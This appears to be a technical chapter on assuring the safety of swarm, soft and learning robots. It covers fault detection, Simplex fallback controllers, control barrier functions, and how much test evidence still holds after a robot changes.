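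In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield studied ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference pushed the whole group towards the beacon. The effect is emergent and needs at least five robots. Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail and measured how long the group took to leave them behind, in ten runs for each kind of failure.

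A dead robot slowed the group only slightly. The group took 387 seconds to get clear of it, compared with an estimated 328 seconds if the failure had caused no delay. A robot with only its motors disabled held the group back for 879 seconds, because it kept sending the infrared signals the robots use to find each other, and its neighbours stayed close to it. With two such robots, the group reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind.

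Larger groups do worse, partly because they are wider and move more slowly. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that each additional robot adds about 88 seconds to the time needed to leave a robot behind. Larger groups also have more robots that can fail in that time, so the expected number of failures grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The number of failures that the group can tolerate, which they put at 10% of its robots, grows only in proportion to its size. The table applies their model to several group sizes, assuming that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from two years of records on 13 robots.

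| Robots | Minutes to leave a failed robot behind | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance that the group copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 | 17 | 8 | under 1% |

A group of 70 robots that run for 24 hours between failures would be about as reliable as the group of 20 in the table.

The exact sizes are doubtful, because the model assumes every failure is of the worst kind and takes its 10% tolerance from groups of ten. But as Bjerknes and Winfield argue, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust by nature, though it does not make every swarm fragile. Cloakroom robots carry jackets separately and are not drawn to each other, so the 98.9% model is more accurate for them in an open room.

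The layout can change how much faulty robots affect healthy ones. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) simulated ten robots that fetched items to a base. In an open arena where every robot knew its position, motor failures in two robots made no difference to what the healthy ones collected. When the robots had to pass through corridors and stay in contact with a chain of others leading back to the base, the same failures cut the median number of items each healthy robot collected in 15 minutes from four to none.

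### Robots that check themselves

A robot can use its own measurements, such as its wheel speed or the time since its last delivery, to look for faults. Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022) at the University of Bristol developed a method for choosing these measurements in *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*. They tested it on a swarm that moves goods inside a building and found measurements with a large effect size for various faults.

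Effect size is the difference between the average healthy reading and the average faulty one, divided by the usual spread of readings. By a common convention, 0.8 counts as large. But if readings follow a bell curve and the robot sets its alarm so that 1% of healthy readings trigger it, an effect size of 0.8 lets it catch only 6% of faulty readings. Averaging 25 independent readings raises this to 95%. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent, so the robot has to space them further apart.

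Averaging also makes the sim-to-real gap more harmful. Suppose that healthy real robots give readings half a standard deviation closer to the faulty value than healthy simulated ones. With a threshold set in simulation, false alarms rise from 1% to about 3% for single readings, but to 57% for averages of 25, because averaging reduces the noise and leaves the offset. The follow-up study, *Building Trustworthiness by Minimizing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Fault Detection for Robot Swarms* (2023), extracted the measures from real robots to evaluate how well the measures transfer. A cloakroom operator should likewise set the healthy baseline using the robots that will do the work. Lee and Hauert (2023) also used such measures to train a controller that decides how the swarm responds to a fault.

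### Robots that judge their neighbours

A robot with a flat battery or a crashed computer cannot report the fault. The usual remedy is to have every robot send a regular signal, so that a missing signal reveals a fault. But the robots with disabled motors in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment would have kept signalling, so their neighbours would have had to detect that they were not moving.

One option is to predict what a healthy robot would do. Millard, Timmis and Winfield detected partial motor failure by comparing a real robot with a simulation of it. Even a healthy robot gradually departs from its simulation, so the simulation has to restart periodically from the robot's real state to limit false alarms. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) has each robot simulate its neighbours in this way. Each robot has to know its neighbours' correct program, so the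 method can't be used in a swarm that evolves new programs in service.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, let the robots learn from each other what is normal:

1. Each robot watches the others within a metre and describes their behaviour by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has moved and whether it has had a close neighbour.
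2. A program modelled on the immune system accepts the behaviour that most robots show and marks rare behaviour as abnormal.
3. After nine seconds, the robots spend one second voting. A robot that has received more than five votes about a neighbour records the verdict and passes it on.

The team simulated 20 robots, one of them faulty. When the swarm did simple tasks such as flocking, it identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average for five of the seven types of fault. The figure was 55% for disconnected proximity sensors and 32% for a sensor that reported neighbours in the wrong positions. In a more complex task, bringing items to a nest, the swarm identified the robot with the wrong-position fault only 1% of the time. The robots hardly used that sensor in this task, so the fault did not show in the robot's behaviour. The fault would do no harm until the robot needed the sensor,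 but the robot could find it earlier by checking itself.

The voting rule also makes the method unsuitable for very small swarms. The five robots in the Bristol trials could not have cast the six votes required about any one robot. A small swarm would need a lower threshold, but the team chose a high one to avoid false alarms.

*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) extended the approach to seven real robots and three tasks. The approach still detected faults when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation.

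### False alarms in a large swarm

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one robot can be too high for a swarm of 100. If each of 100 healthy robots has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each check, at least one gives a false alarm in 63% of checks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Some checks produce several, so the average is one false alarm per check. If one robot is faulty and the check detects it 90% of the time, about half of the robots flagged are healthy. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in a check to 1%, the rate for each robot would have to be about 0.01%.

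People have to deal with these alarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues require that each trained person monitor no more than 20 robots, and that fewer than five robots request help at the same time. A swarm of 100 robots would need at least five people, who would together receive about six false reports a minute.

Voting helps if the voters make independent mistakes. If seven neighbours each misjudge a healthy robot 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.3% of the time. But neighbours watch the same behaviour and can all misread it. In two of the flocking runs by Tarapore and colleagues, the swarm flagged healthy robots that started far from the flock and took 40 to 120 seconds to find it. Across all tasks, the swarm classified healthy robots correctly 97% to 99% of the time. At 98%, a swarm of 100 healthy robots would have about two wrongly flagged at any moment.

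A false alarm does less harm if the response is mild. O'Keeffe compared shutting a suspect robot down on the spot with sending it back to base for maintenance. Robots shut down on the spot became obstacles. Other robots spent longer near them while trying to get past, so they were more likely to fail there too, which made the obstacle larger. Sending robots back worked about as well or better in almost every case. The main exception was a swarm of five robots that needed each other to find their way.

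On O'Keeffe's scale, a part in perfect condition scores 1, and its score falls towards 0 as it wears. The swarm usually collected most when robots went back at a score between 0.6 and 0.8. Robots that went back earlier interrupted their work too often, and those that went later had trouble getting home. His detector, which compares each robot's behaviour with that of the others, caught worn motors at a median score of 0.63 but worn sensors only at 0.52, below that range.

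### When the minority is right

Treating common behaviour as normal lets a swarm adapt with few false alarms. Tarapore and colleagues had all 20 robots switch from one task to another, either all at once or one by one, and the swarm flagged healthy robots as faulty no more than 1% of the time on average. When the team removed the items the robots were fetching, false alarms rose to 3% while the robots adjusted.

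The same rule fails when most robots are wrong. If dust wears down the wheels of all the cloakroom robots at a similar rate, none stands out, and a new robot with good wheels looks abnormal. O'Keeffe's detector would probably have this problem too. His simulated robots wore at different rates, which made the worst ones easier to spot. The rule can also fail when robots adapt. If most learn a short cut past the fire exit, they may vote that the few still going the long way round are faulty.

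Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, trained classifiers that each robot uses to check itself and others for faults. They report that in simulation the method works well whatever share of the swarm is faulty. A trained classifier does not need most of the robots to be healthy, but it may misclassify a useful new behaviour as a fault if its training data contained nothing similar.

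Neither kind of detector should decide whether a robot is keeping to a safety limit, because a robot in front of the fire exit breaks the rule even if the whole swarm is there too. Each robot can compare its own position with the forbidden zone, and no vote should overrule the result. If many robots suddenly seem abnormal, the operator should look for a shared cause, such as a wet floor or a software update, before removing any of them.

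### Robots that send false data

Voting also assumes that robots send accurate data, but a robot may send false data because a sensor is broken or someone has taken control of it. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that one such robot can severely disrupt a swarm.

Tarapore and colleagues tested their method against broken sensors and motors, but not against robots that send false information, which could exploit it in two ways. First, one of the six features depends partly on a turning rate reported by the robot being judged. Second, robots accept a neighbour's verdict without recounting the votes, so a single robot could falsely announce that a healthy one is faulty. Requiring every verdict to carry six digitally signed votes would prevent this, unless one attacker controlled six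 robots. An open swarm therefore needs to control which robots join before it can rely on votes. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) instead used a token economy recorded on a blockchain, which O'Keeffe lists among the ways to keep failed robots from interfering.

Oğuz and colleagues address false data that comes and goes, which is harder to detect than a permanent fault. Their robots move in formation behind a leader, and most of them get position data from two robots closer to the leader. Before any fault occurs, each robot sets up a backup route to the leader through other robots. It then uses a statistical test to compare the data from both routes, and switches to the backup for as long as it detects a fault.

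In simulations of 20 robots, the method detected about 90% of faults when one of a robot's two sources was wrong half the time, but about 22% when that source was wrong only 1% of the time. False alarms were also most common when faults were rare, at 33% even with little radio noise. The method is therefore weakest in a well-maintained swarm, where most of its alarms would be false.

In a swarm of 200 robots with a 10% chance of faults, nearly all the robots kept formation, whereas an unprotected swarm lost it within 25 seconds. When Oğuz and colleagues raised the chance to 35% for 20 seconds, about half of the robots dropped out. They attribute this to the number of undetected faults, but in their worked example undetected faults fall slightly, from 4% to 3.5%, so the losses need another explanation.

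The method also assumes the leader has no faults. If the leader sent false positions, both routes would carry the same error and comparing them would not reveal it, so the leader needs a separate check.

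## Falling back to a safe controller

A drone's alarm helps only if a simpler controller is ready on board to take over. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The high-performance controller may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.

Simplex dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the systems ran. It therefore suits robots that change in service. The main controller can keep learning without a new proof each time, as long as the monitor and the fallback still work.

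Traditionally, engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. This rules out fallbacks that perform well but are hard to prove safe, such as a second neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally issue unsafe commands still prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

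### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM publishes a version of this design for aviation, mainly for unmanned aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The current edition, F3269-21, sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and the system has failed if it does. The fallback takes over when the aircraft reaches the inner limit, and must then bring it back inside that limit or at least keep it from reaching the outer one.

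The designer must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and make sure that switching controllers does not jolt the aircraft. The designer must also work out the conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback are known to work, and the operator may use the system only in those conditions. A drone that learns to fly faster can leave them even if its software has no fault.

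ASTM expects makers to upgrade the unproven controller after certification with few changes to the approval, though a regulator still has to agree. It also warns designers against using a fallback to make up for a badly designed main controller.

### Why the fallback needs a healthy drone

Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s towards the edge of its permitted airspace. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The drone must switch at a distance of

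$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 \text{ m}$$

If worn motors or propellers reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 32.6 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 27 metres, the drone crosses the boundary at 6.7 m/s and stops 5.6 metres beyond it. The fallback's program has not changed, but any proof about it that assumes braking at 5 m/s² no longer applies to this drone.

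Learning can cause the same problem by changing a robot's speed. As the drone that Ren and colleagues flew learned to fly faster, its stopping distance would have grown from 1.0 to 7.5 metres, given the braking and delay assumed here. A switching distance set at the start would therefore soon have been far too short.

The monitor should therefore calculate the distance using the drone's current speed and the operator's regular measurements of its braking. ASTM allows thresholds that change during flight but notes that they may be imprecise and need a safety margin. Alternatively, the maker can assume braking of 4 m/s² from the beginning. This reduces usable airspace by 5.6 metres at 15 m/s, and the operator still has to ground the drone when its braking falls below 4 m/s².

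### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex switch takes all control from the main controller, while a safety filter leaves the main controller running and changes only the commands that would be unsafe. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a filter for single unsafe actions and a switch for more serious problems.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative outside the safe region. For every safe state, the machine must also have at least one available command *u* that satisfies

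$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The filter picks the command closest to the one the main controller wanted that meets this condition. Well inside the safe region, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

For the braking drone, *h* can be the distance to the boundary minus the distance needed to stop. If the delay is zero, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, and the condition limits the drone's acceleration towards the boundary to

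$$u \le -a + \frac{a\,\alpha\, h}{v}$$

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter forbids any further acceleration once the drone is 37.5 metres from the boundary. If the drone were still at that speed at 30 metres, the filter would require braking of 2.5 m/s², and at 22.5 metres the full 5 m/s².

This filter also relies on the braking figure, but an error in that figure causes a smaller overshoot. If the real limit is 4 m/s² and the main controller keeps commanding 15 m/s, the drone overshoots by about 35 centimetres, compared with 5.6 metres for the switch, because the filter starts slowing the drone much earlier. A larger α would let the drone fly fast for longer and increase the overshoot.

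### Tests in the air

The US Air Force already uses a fallback of this kind in F-16s, with the pilot in the role of the unproven controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes over from the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is *h*. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

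$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. λ reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The number β sets how early the backup begins to intervene.

In 14 tests over five flights, the team told the pilot to try to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, sometimes several at once. In one test, the pilot did this repeatedly for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g, because the team limited only the commanded g-force and the aircraft's response was more complicated than their model. It also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup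 more control, but chose to leave the pilot some authority.

These results are strong for a system that supervises a pilot but are weaker evidence for a learning drone, because a faulty learned controller can swing its commands between extremes faster than a person would. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, which matters much more to a small drone than to a fighter. Singletary and colleagues report earlier outdoor tests in which a similar filter brought a four-rotor drone flying at over 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a virtual fence, but that drone also had a human pilot.

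The modified F-15, whose limiter could disconnect its learning networks, is more like the learning drone, but it had a pilot on board who could take over.

### Limiting force and heat in soft robots

A soft robot can use a filter to limit how hard it presses. Dickson and colleagues tested theirs on an arm with two air-driven segments, which pushed against a flexible plastic sheet attached to a force gauge. They used the sheet's known stiffness to convert a force limit of about 0.22 newtons into a limit on how far the arm's tip could push the sheet. A control barrier function kept the tip within that distance.

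Without the filter, the arm exceeded the force limit by 21%. At the loosest of the filter's three settings, the peak force was 9% below the limit, and at the middle setting it was 17% below. At the strictest setting, the arm never touched the sheet. But the filter checked only the tip, and in some tests other parts of the arm pressed on the sheet. Settings looser than these three could let the arm exceed the limit, probably because it moved too far between calculations.

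The grocery gripper could not use this method unchanged, because the method works when the object is softer than the robot, and an egg is much harder than a silicone finger. An eggshell hardly deforms before it cracks, so the gripper can infer little about the force from the position of its fingertip and needs to measure the force directly. The gripper also has to touch the egg, so it cannot use a filter that prevents all contact, as filters for rigid robots often do. In *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, a simulated soft robot that had to avoid contact failed to finish its task, whereas one with a force limit finished it safely.

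Some soft robots also need protection from their own actuators. *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a limiter for a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal wires inside it. The limiter measures each wire's temperature and calculates the maximum power that will keep the wire below its temperature limit. If the main controller requests more, the limiter supplies only that maximum. This requires a model of how the wire heats up, but not of how the limb bends, which is much harder to predict.

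When a wall stopped the limb from reaching its target angle, the main controller alone kept heating the wire until the researchers switched it off by hand. With the limiter, the temperature levelled off at the limit and the limb failed to reach the angle. The limiter has a setting for how quickly the wire may approach its maximum temperature. At faster settings, the wire slightly exceeded the maximum because the heating model was imprecise. The team had set the limits artificially low, between 60 and 90 °C, so these errors did no damage. A maker should leave a similar margin, and widen it if ageing wires heat up differently.

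### What counts as safe

ASTM defines a safe state only as one within acceptable limits, so the designer has to decide what the fallback should actually do.

Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so the drone eventually has to land or return to base. Returning takes more energy and requires a working position sensor, while landing at once requires clear ground below. If the designer gives the drone several fallbacks, ASTM requires a fixed order of priority, for example by lowest risk. A sensible order might be to return to base if battery and position data allow it, otherwise to fly to the nearest approved landing site, and to descend immediately only if the drone can do neither.

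Releasing the air from an inflatable gripper makes it harmless, but also makes it drop whatever it is carrying, such as an egg. If the controller fails, the valves should close and hold the pressure until the arm has lowered the item, and only then release the air. If the pressure is too high, the gripper should reduce it to the lowest level that still holds the item. If a person's hand is caught, the gripper should release the air immediately, even if the item breaks. A burst finger loses its air whatever the controller does, so the arm should always carry fragile items as low as it can.

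Stopping every robot in a swarm prevents collisions, but some may stop in the wrong place. In the Bristol trials, an emergency stop at a random moment would have left a robot in front of the fire exit about 37% of the time. A better fallback sends robots out of the forbidden zone and its buffer before they stop. Even from the far corner, the shortest way out is 1.35 metres, which takes a little over five seconds at 0.25 m/s. A robot about to hit someone still has to stop at once, and staff have to remove any robot that cannot move.

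### How a fallback can fail

The first danger is repeated switching. The fallback moves the drone away from a boundary and returns control to the learned controller, which flies back towards the boundary, and the cycle repeats. This could not happen in the original Simplex design, because the fallback kept control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the main controller can take over again after retraining, which is more useful but brings the risk back. Filters can have the same problem. In a simulation from *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), an aircraft with a blended controller stayed out of forbidden airspace but rolled violently from side to side along the edge.

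One remedy is a minimum time between switches. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) uses this in a simulated drone that chooses between controller settings that are all safe, so holding any of them for a while does no harm. In a Simplex system, only the fallback is assured to be safe, so the minimum time should delay the return to the learned controller but never the switch to the fallback. The drone should also be well clear of the boundary before it returns control.

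Handover may also come too late. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres during each extra tenth of a second. Monitors that gather statistical evidence are often too slow for this, as Cao and colleagues found with their simulated arm. The drone therefore needs a switching rule based on its distance and speed, which works whatever the cause of the problem. The slower monitor can check for causes, such as worn motors. Even the fast rule depends on the accuracy of its numbers, and Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee.

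When the main controller is reliable, the fallback may go unused for months while the drone wears. If the fallback develops a fault at a random time, the fault stays hidden for an average of six months with yearly tests, or three and a half days with weekly tests. A short braking test in open air at the start of each flight would check both the switch to the fallback and the fallback itself, and would measure the braking performance that the switching distance depends on.

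Such a test does not show whether the fallback works after a crash or a sensor failure. Hard collisions can corrupt a drone's estimates of its position and speed, which the braking fallback needs. *REFLEX* (2026) presents a recovery controller that steadies soft-framed drones without those estimates. This controller is learned, so it would need its own assurance before it could serve as the verified fallback. Still, any fallback for use after a collision should work without position and speed estimates.

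A fault or a loss of satellite positioning can make many drones fall back at once. If ten drones return to one landing pad and each occupies it for 30 seconds, the last has to wait four and a half minutes, perhaps on a nearly empty battery. Identical drones also share software faults. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical operations, cites experience from nuclear power, where engineers guard against such faults by using differently designed systems. Doing the same for drones would mean verifying more than one fallback.

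Drones flying close together can also endanger each other even when every fallback works as intended. Suppose two drones fly in line at 15 m/s, five metres apart, and both brake at once. If the one in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the worn one behind at 4 m/s², the second needs 5.6 metres more to stop, so it hits the first. Testers should therefore trigger the fallback on the whole group at once, with new and worn drones mixed, first in simulation and then with wide gaps between real drones.

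## Deciding whether old test evidence still holds

When a monitor reveals a change in a robot, or its maker installs an update, somebody has to decide how much of the test record still applies. A short calculation shows how much evidence is at stake. If a robot fails at a steady average rate λ, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is *e*^(−λ*t*). As with the gripper's grasps, 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires this chance to be at most 5%:

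$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,740 hours in total.

Twenty identical robots working day and night gather 3,360 hours in a week, which is enough. But if each robot learns separately, each has only its own 168 hours, which support a rate of about one failure in 56 hours. Even that rate is generous, because each robot changed during the week as it learned.

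The pooled hours still support a weaker claim. If none of the twenty robots fails, their average rate is below one failure in 1,000 hours, even if they all differ. But the same record could come from nineteen robots that never fail and one that fails every 56 hours on average, and a person working next to that one would face a much higher failure rate than the average for the group.

In a swarm, the hours of evidence also depend on the kind of failure. Twenty cloakroom robots running for a week provide 3,360 hours of evidence about broken wheels, but only 168 hours about blocked fire exits, because whether an exit gets blocked depends on the whole group, and there is only one group.

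Showing that failures are very rare takes far more evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that proving driverless cars have very low accident rates through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They also analysed 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating its software, so the miles came from many versions of it.

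### When evidence carries over

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this rule can reasonably be called too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, though they can. It is hard to decide how much less weight to give the old evidence after a change.

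Evidence about a part remains valid if the part and the demands on it stay the same. A new search program for the cloakroom robots leaves their battery tests valid, unless it makes the robots drive faster or further.

Evidence also remains valid if a change stays within the bounds that the tests covered. If testers flew a learning drone at the extremes of its permitted weights and at many settings in between, the tests still apply when its weights later move within those limits. A count of failure-free hours is harder to carry over, because those hours reflect only the settings the drone happened to use.

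Otherwise, the maker has to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for this:

- **A repair.** The maker has removed a known defect. Repairs sometimes introduce new defects, so the maker's confidence should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.
- **An added safeguard.** An independent safety monitor can only reduce the number of situations in which the system fails, as long as the monitor does not cause failures of its own.
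- **A harder test.** The robot passed tests that contained more of the difficult cases than it will meet in service.

In the earlier example, the gripper drops 2% of sponges and 8% of strawberries. Its overall drop rate is therefore 6.8% in a test with 80% strawberries, but 5% in a warehouse with equal numbers of each. The test result is cautious for the warehouse, but only while the drop rate for each item stays the same, and both rates can change as the gripper's fingers age.

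None of these arguments applies to a drone that has learned something new, because learning is neither a repair of a known defect nor an added safeguard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions to support reliability claims for learned components is probably infeasible, because people cannot explain how the models work.

### How much a better version inherits

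Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence in a new system one can gain from the argument that it is "no worse" than the old one. They consider a program, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, that replaces an older one with the same job in the same surroundings. They measure reliability as the probability that the system fails when called upon, and assume that the tests are independent and represent real use.

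In the simplest realistic case of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states how likely it is that the old system's failure probability is below some value, and how likely it is that the new system is no worse. Many probability distributions fit these two beliefs. The method finds the distribution that gives the worst prediction after the new system has passed its tests.

The table shows the method's worst-case average number of failures per 1,000 demands on the new system, for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000.

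| Tests passed by the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 21 | 11 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before any tests, the worst case includes a new system that fails every time. Ten successful tests rule that out, so the figures drop quickly. But they never drop below one in 1,000, because the assessor has not claimed that either system is better than that, and the worst case therefore puts both at exactly that value. By comparison, 10,000 successful tests with no old record would support a failure rate of one in 3,300 at 95% confidence.

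The assessor can remove this floor by also stating how likely the old system is to have no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident of that, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 10,000 successful tests lower the worst case to about one failure in 27,000 demands. A short shutdown program may have no faults, but nobody can claim that of a silicone finger, which will eventually tear. The claim would also be very hard to justify for a learned flight controller.

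Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the estimate for the old system as the starting point for the new one, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the estimated failure probability after 10,000 successful tests would be about one in 12,000 with this approach, whereas the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs is one in 7,200. The old estimate gives some weight to very high failure probabilities, which a few successful tests rule out. But the new system's failure probability could be moderately high, which takes many more tests to rule out.

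An improvement argument therefore saves testing only if it is very strong. In another of their examples, with 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a failure probability of about one in 8,800. By the ordinary formula, that would take only about 40,000 tests. With complete confidence, 100,000 tests support about one in 38,000, which would take 175,000 by the ordinary formula. The comparison is rough because the ordinary formula gives a 99% confidence limit and theirs gives an average.

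Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a system that stays the same while its surroundings change. In their example, a driverless car had no failures in winter and is now being assessed for summer, when 9% of traffic scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, and wants to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

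They also report that, after 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. These figures seem too high for a worst case. With the same inputs, Salako and colleagues' formulas give 82.7% and 84.7%. By either calculation, an old scenario is much weaker evidence than a new one.

A longer winter record can lower confidence. By the formulas of Salako and colleagues, confidence peaks at 85.8% after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 75.5% after 10,000, which is lower than with no winter record. The long record suggests that the car almost never fails in winter. If so, the car could be worse in summer and still be consistent with the assessor's 10% doubt. The assessor would need separate evidence that a car this good in winter cannot be bad in summer.

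Engineers can wrongly assume that new conditions will be no harder than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which was reused on Ariane 5 because of this assumption. A drone operator who moves to a new city can make the same mistake.

### Box-stackers and surgical robots

Service experience is most useful when failures are frequent enough to count and harmless enough to allow. John Downer, who led the Bristol project's work on regulation, makes this point on the TAS Functionality Node's *Regulation* page. Regulators can establish the reliability of a robot that stacks boxes in an empty room by counting the boxes it drops. He argues that it would be neither ethical nor even empirically possible to establish a surgical robot's reliability by counting mishaps.

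The arithmetic supports him for rare, serious failures. To show with 95% confidence that a box-stacker drops fewer than one box in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 boxes without a drop, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds per box. To show with the same confidence that a surgical robot causes fewer than one death in 100,000 operations, a hospital would need about 300,000 operations without a death. At 500 operations a year, one robot would take 600 years.

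But surgical robots also have more common and less serious failures. A run of 149 operations without a particular minor complication is enough to show that its rate is below 2%. Collecting this evidence can be ethical if patients consent and a surgeon is ready to take over. Downer's distinction therefore applies better to kinds of failure than to kinds of robot.

The cloakroom swarm's operator can learn from service how often guests wait too long for a jacket, but must find out how often robots block the exit before there is a fire. Similarly, the drone's operator can count tracking errors during use, but must not wait for crashes onto people to learn how often they happen.

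Downer adds that regulators can assess conventional mechanical parts and explicit code in ways that do not work for soft or learned components. Because makers of soft and learning robots can learn less from analysis, they depend more on service experience, but each change in the robot makes that experience less relevant.

Testing has limits for conventional software too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that airliners seem to be more reliable than engineering tests and models should be able to guarantee. One plausible reason is that their designs change slowly, so experience with one model remains useful for the next, whereas a drone that learns a new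 way to fly in 100 seconds has no comparable history.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change is too expensive, but repeating only the tests of the changed part misses effects elsewhere in the system. To decide which tests to repeat, the engineer needs a record of the parts, versions and conditions each test result depends on. The table gives examples for the three robots.

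| Change | Evidence to keep | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper gets fingers from a new batch of the same silicone | Arm speed, valve timing, camera recognition | Pressure and curvature, leaks, grip force, a series of grasps |
| The cloakroom robots get a new rule for finding carriers | Weight, battery capacity, motor strength | Fire exit, jamming and delivery times, for every permitted number of robots |
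| The drone's weights move within their tested limit | All tests that covered the whole limit | A short check of tracking and braking |
| Engineers retrain the fixed part of the drone's network | Frame and motor strength, the fallback controller on its own | All learning and stability tests, handover to the fallback |

After an update, engineers can start with tests that are quick or that earlier versions failed, since these may reveal a bad version with little testing. For the drone, they would rerun the dangerous flights that testers recorded in simulation. If the drone passes, that does not establish its failure rate, because the engineers may have designed the update to pass those particular flights.

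Good records also limit how much test evidence a change invalidates. If an update changes only how a drone's camera handles rain, an operator who has recorded a separate estimate for each situation could keep the dry-weather estimates, after checking that images taken in dry weather still produce the same output.

Herd and colleagues, whose monitor keeps such estimates, also suggest collecting evidence in shadow mode, in which a new component processes live data without controlling anything. This suits a camera program that recognises landing sites, but it works less well for a flight controller, because the drone never carries out the new controller's commands and so never reaches the states they would lead to.

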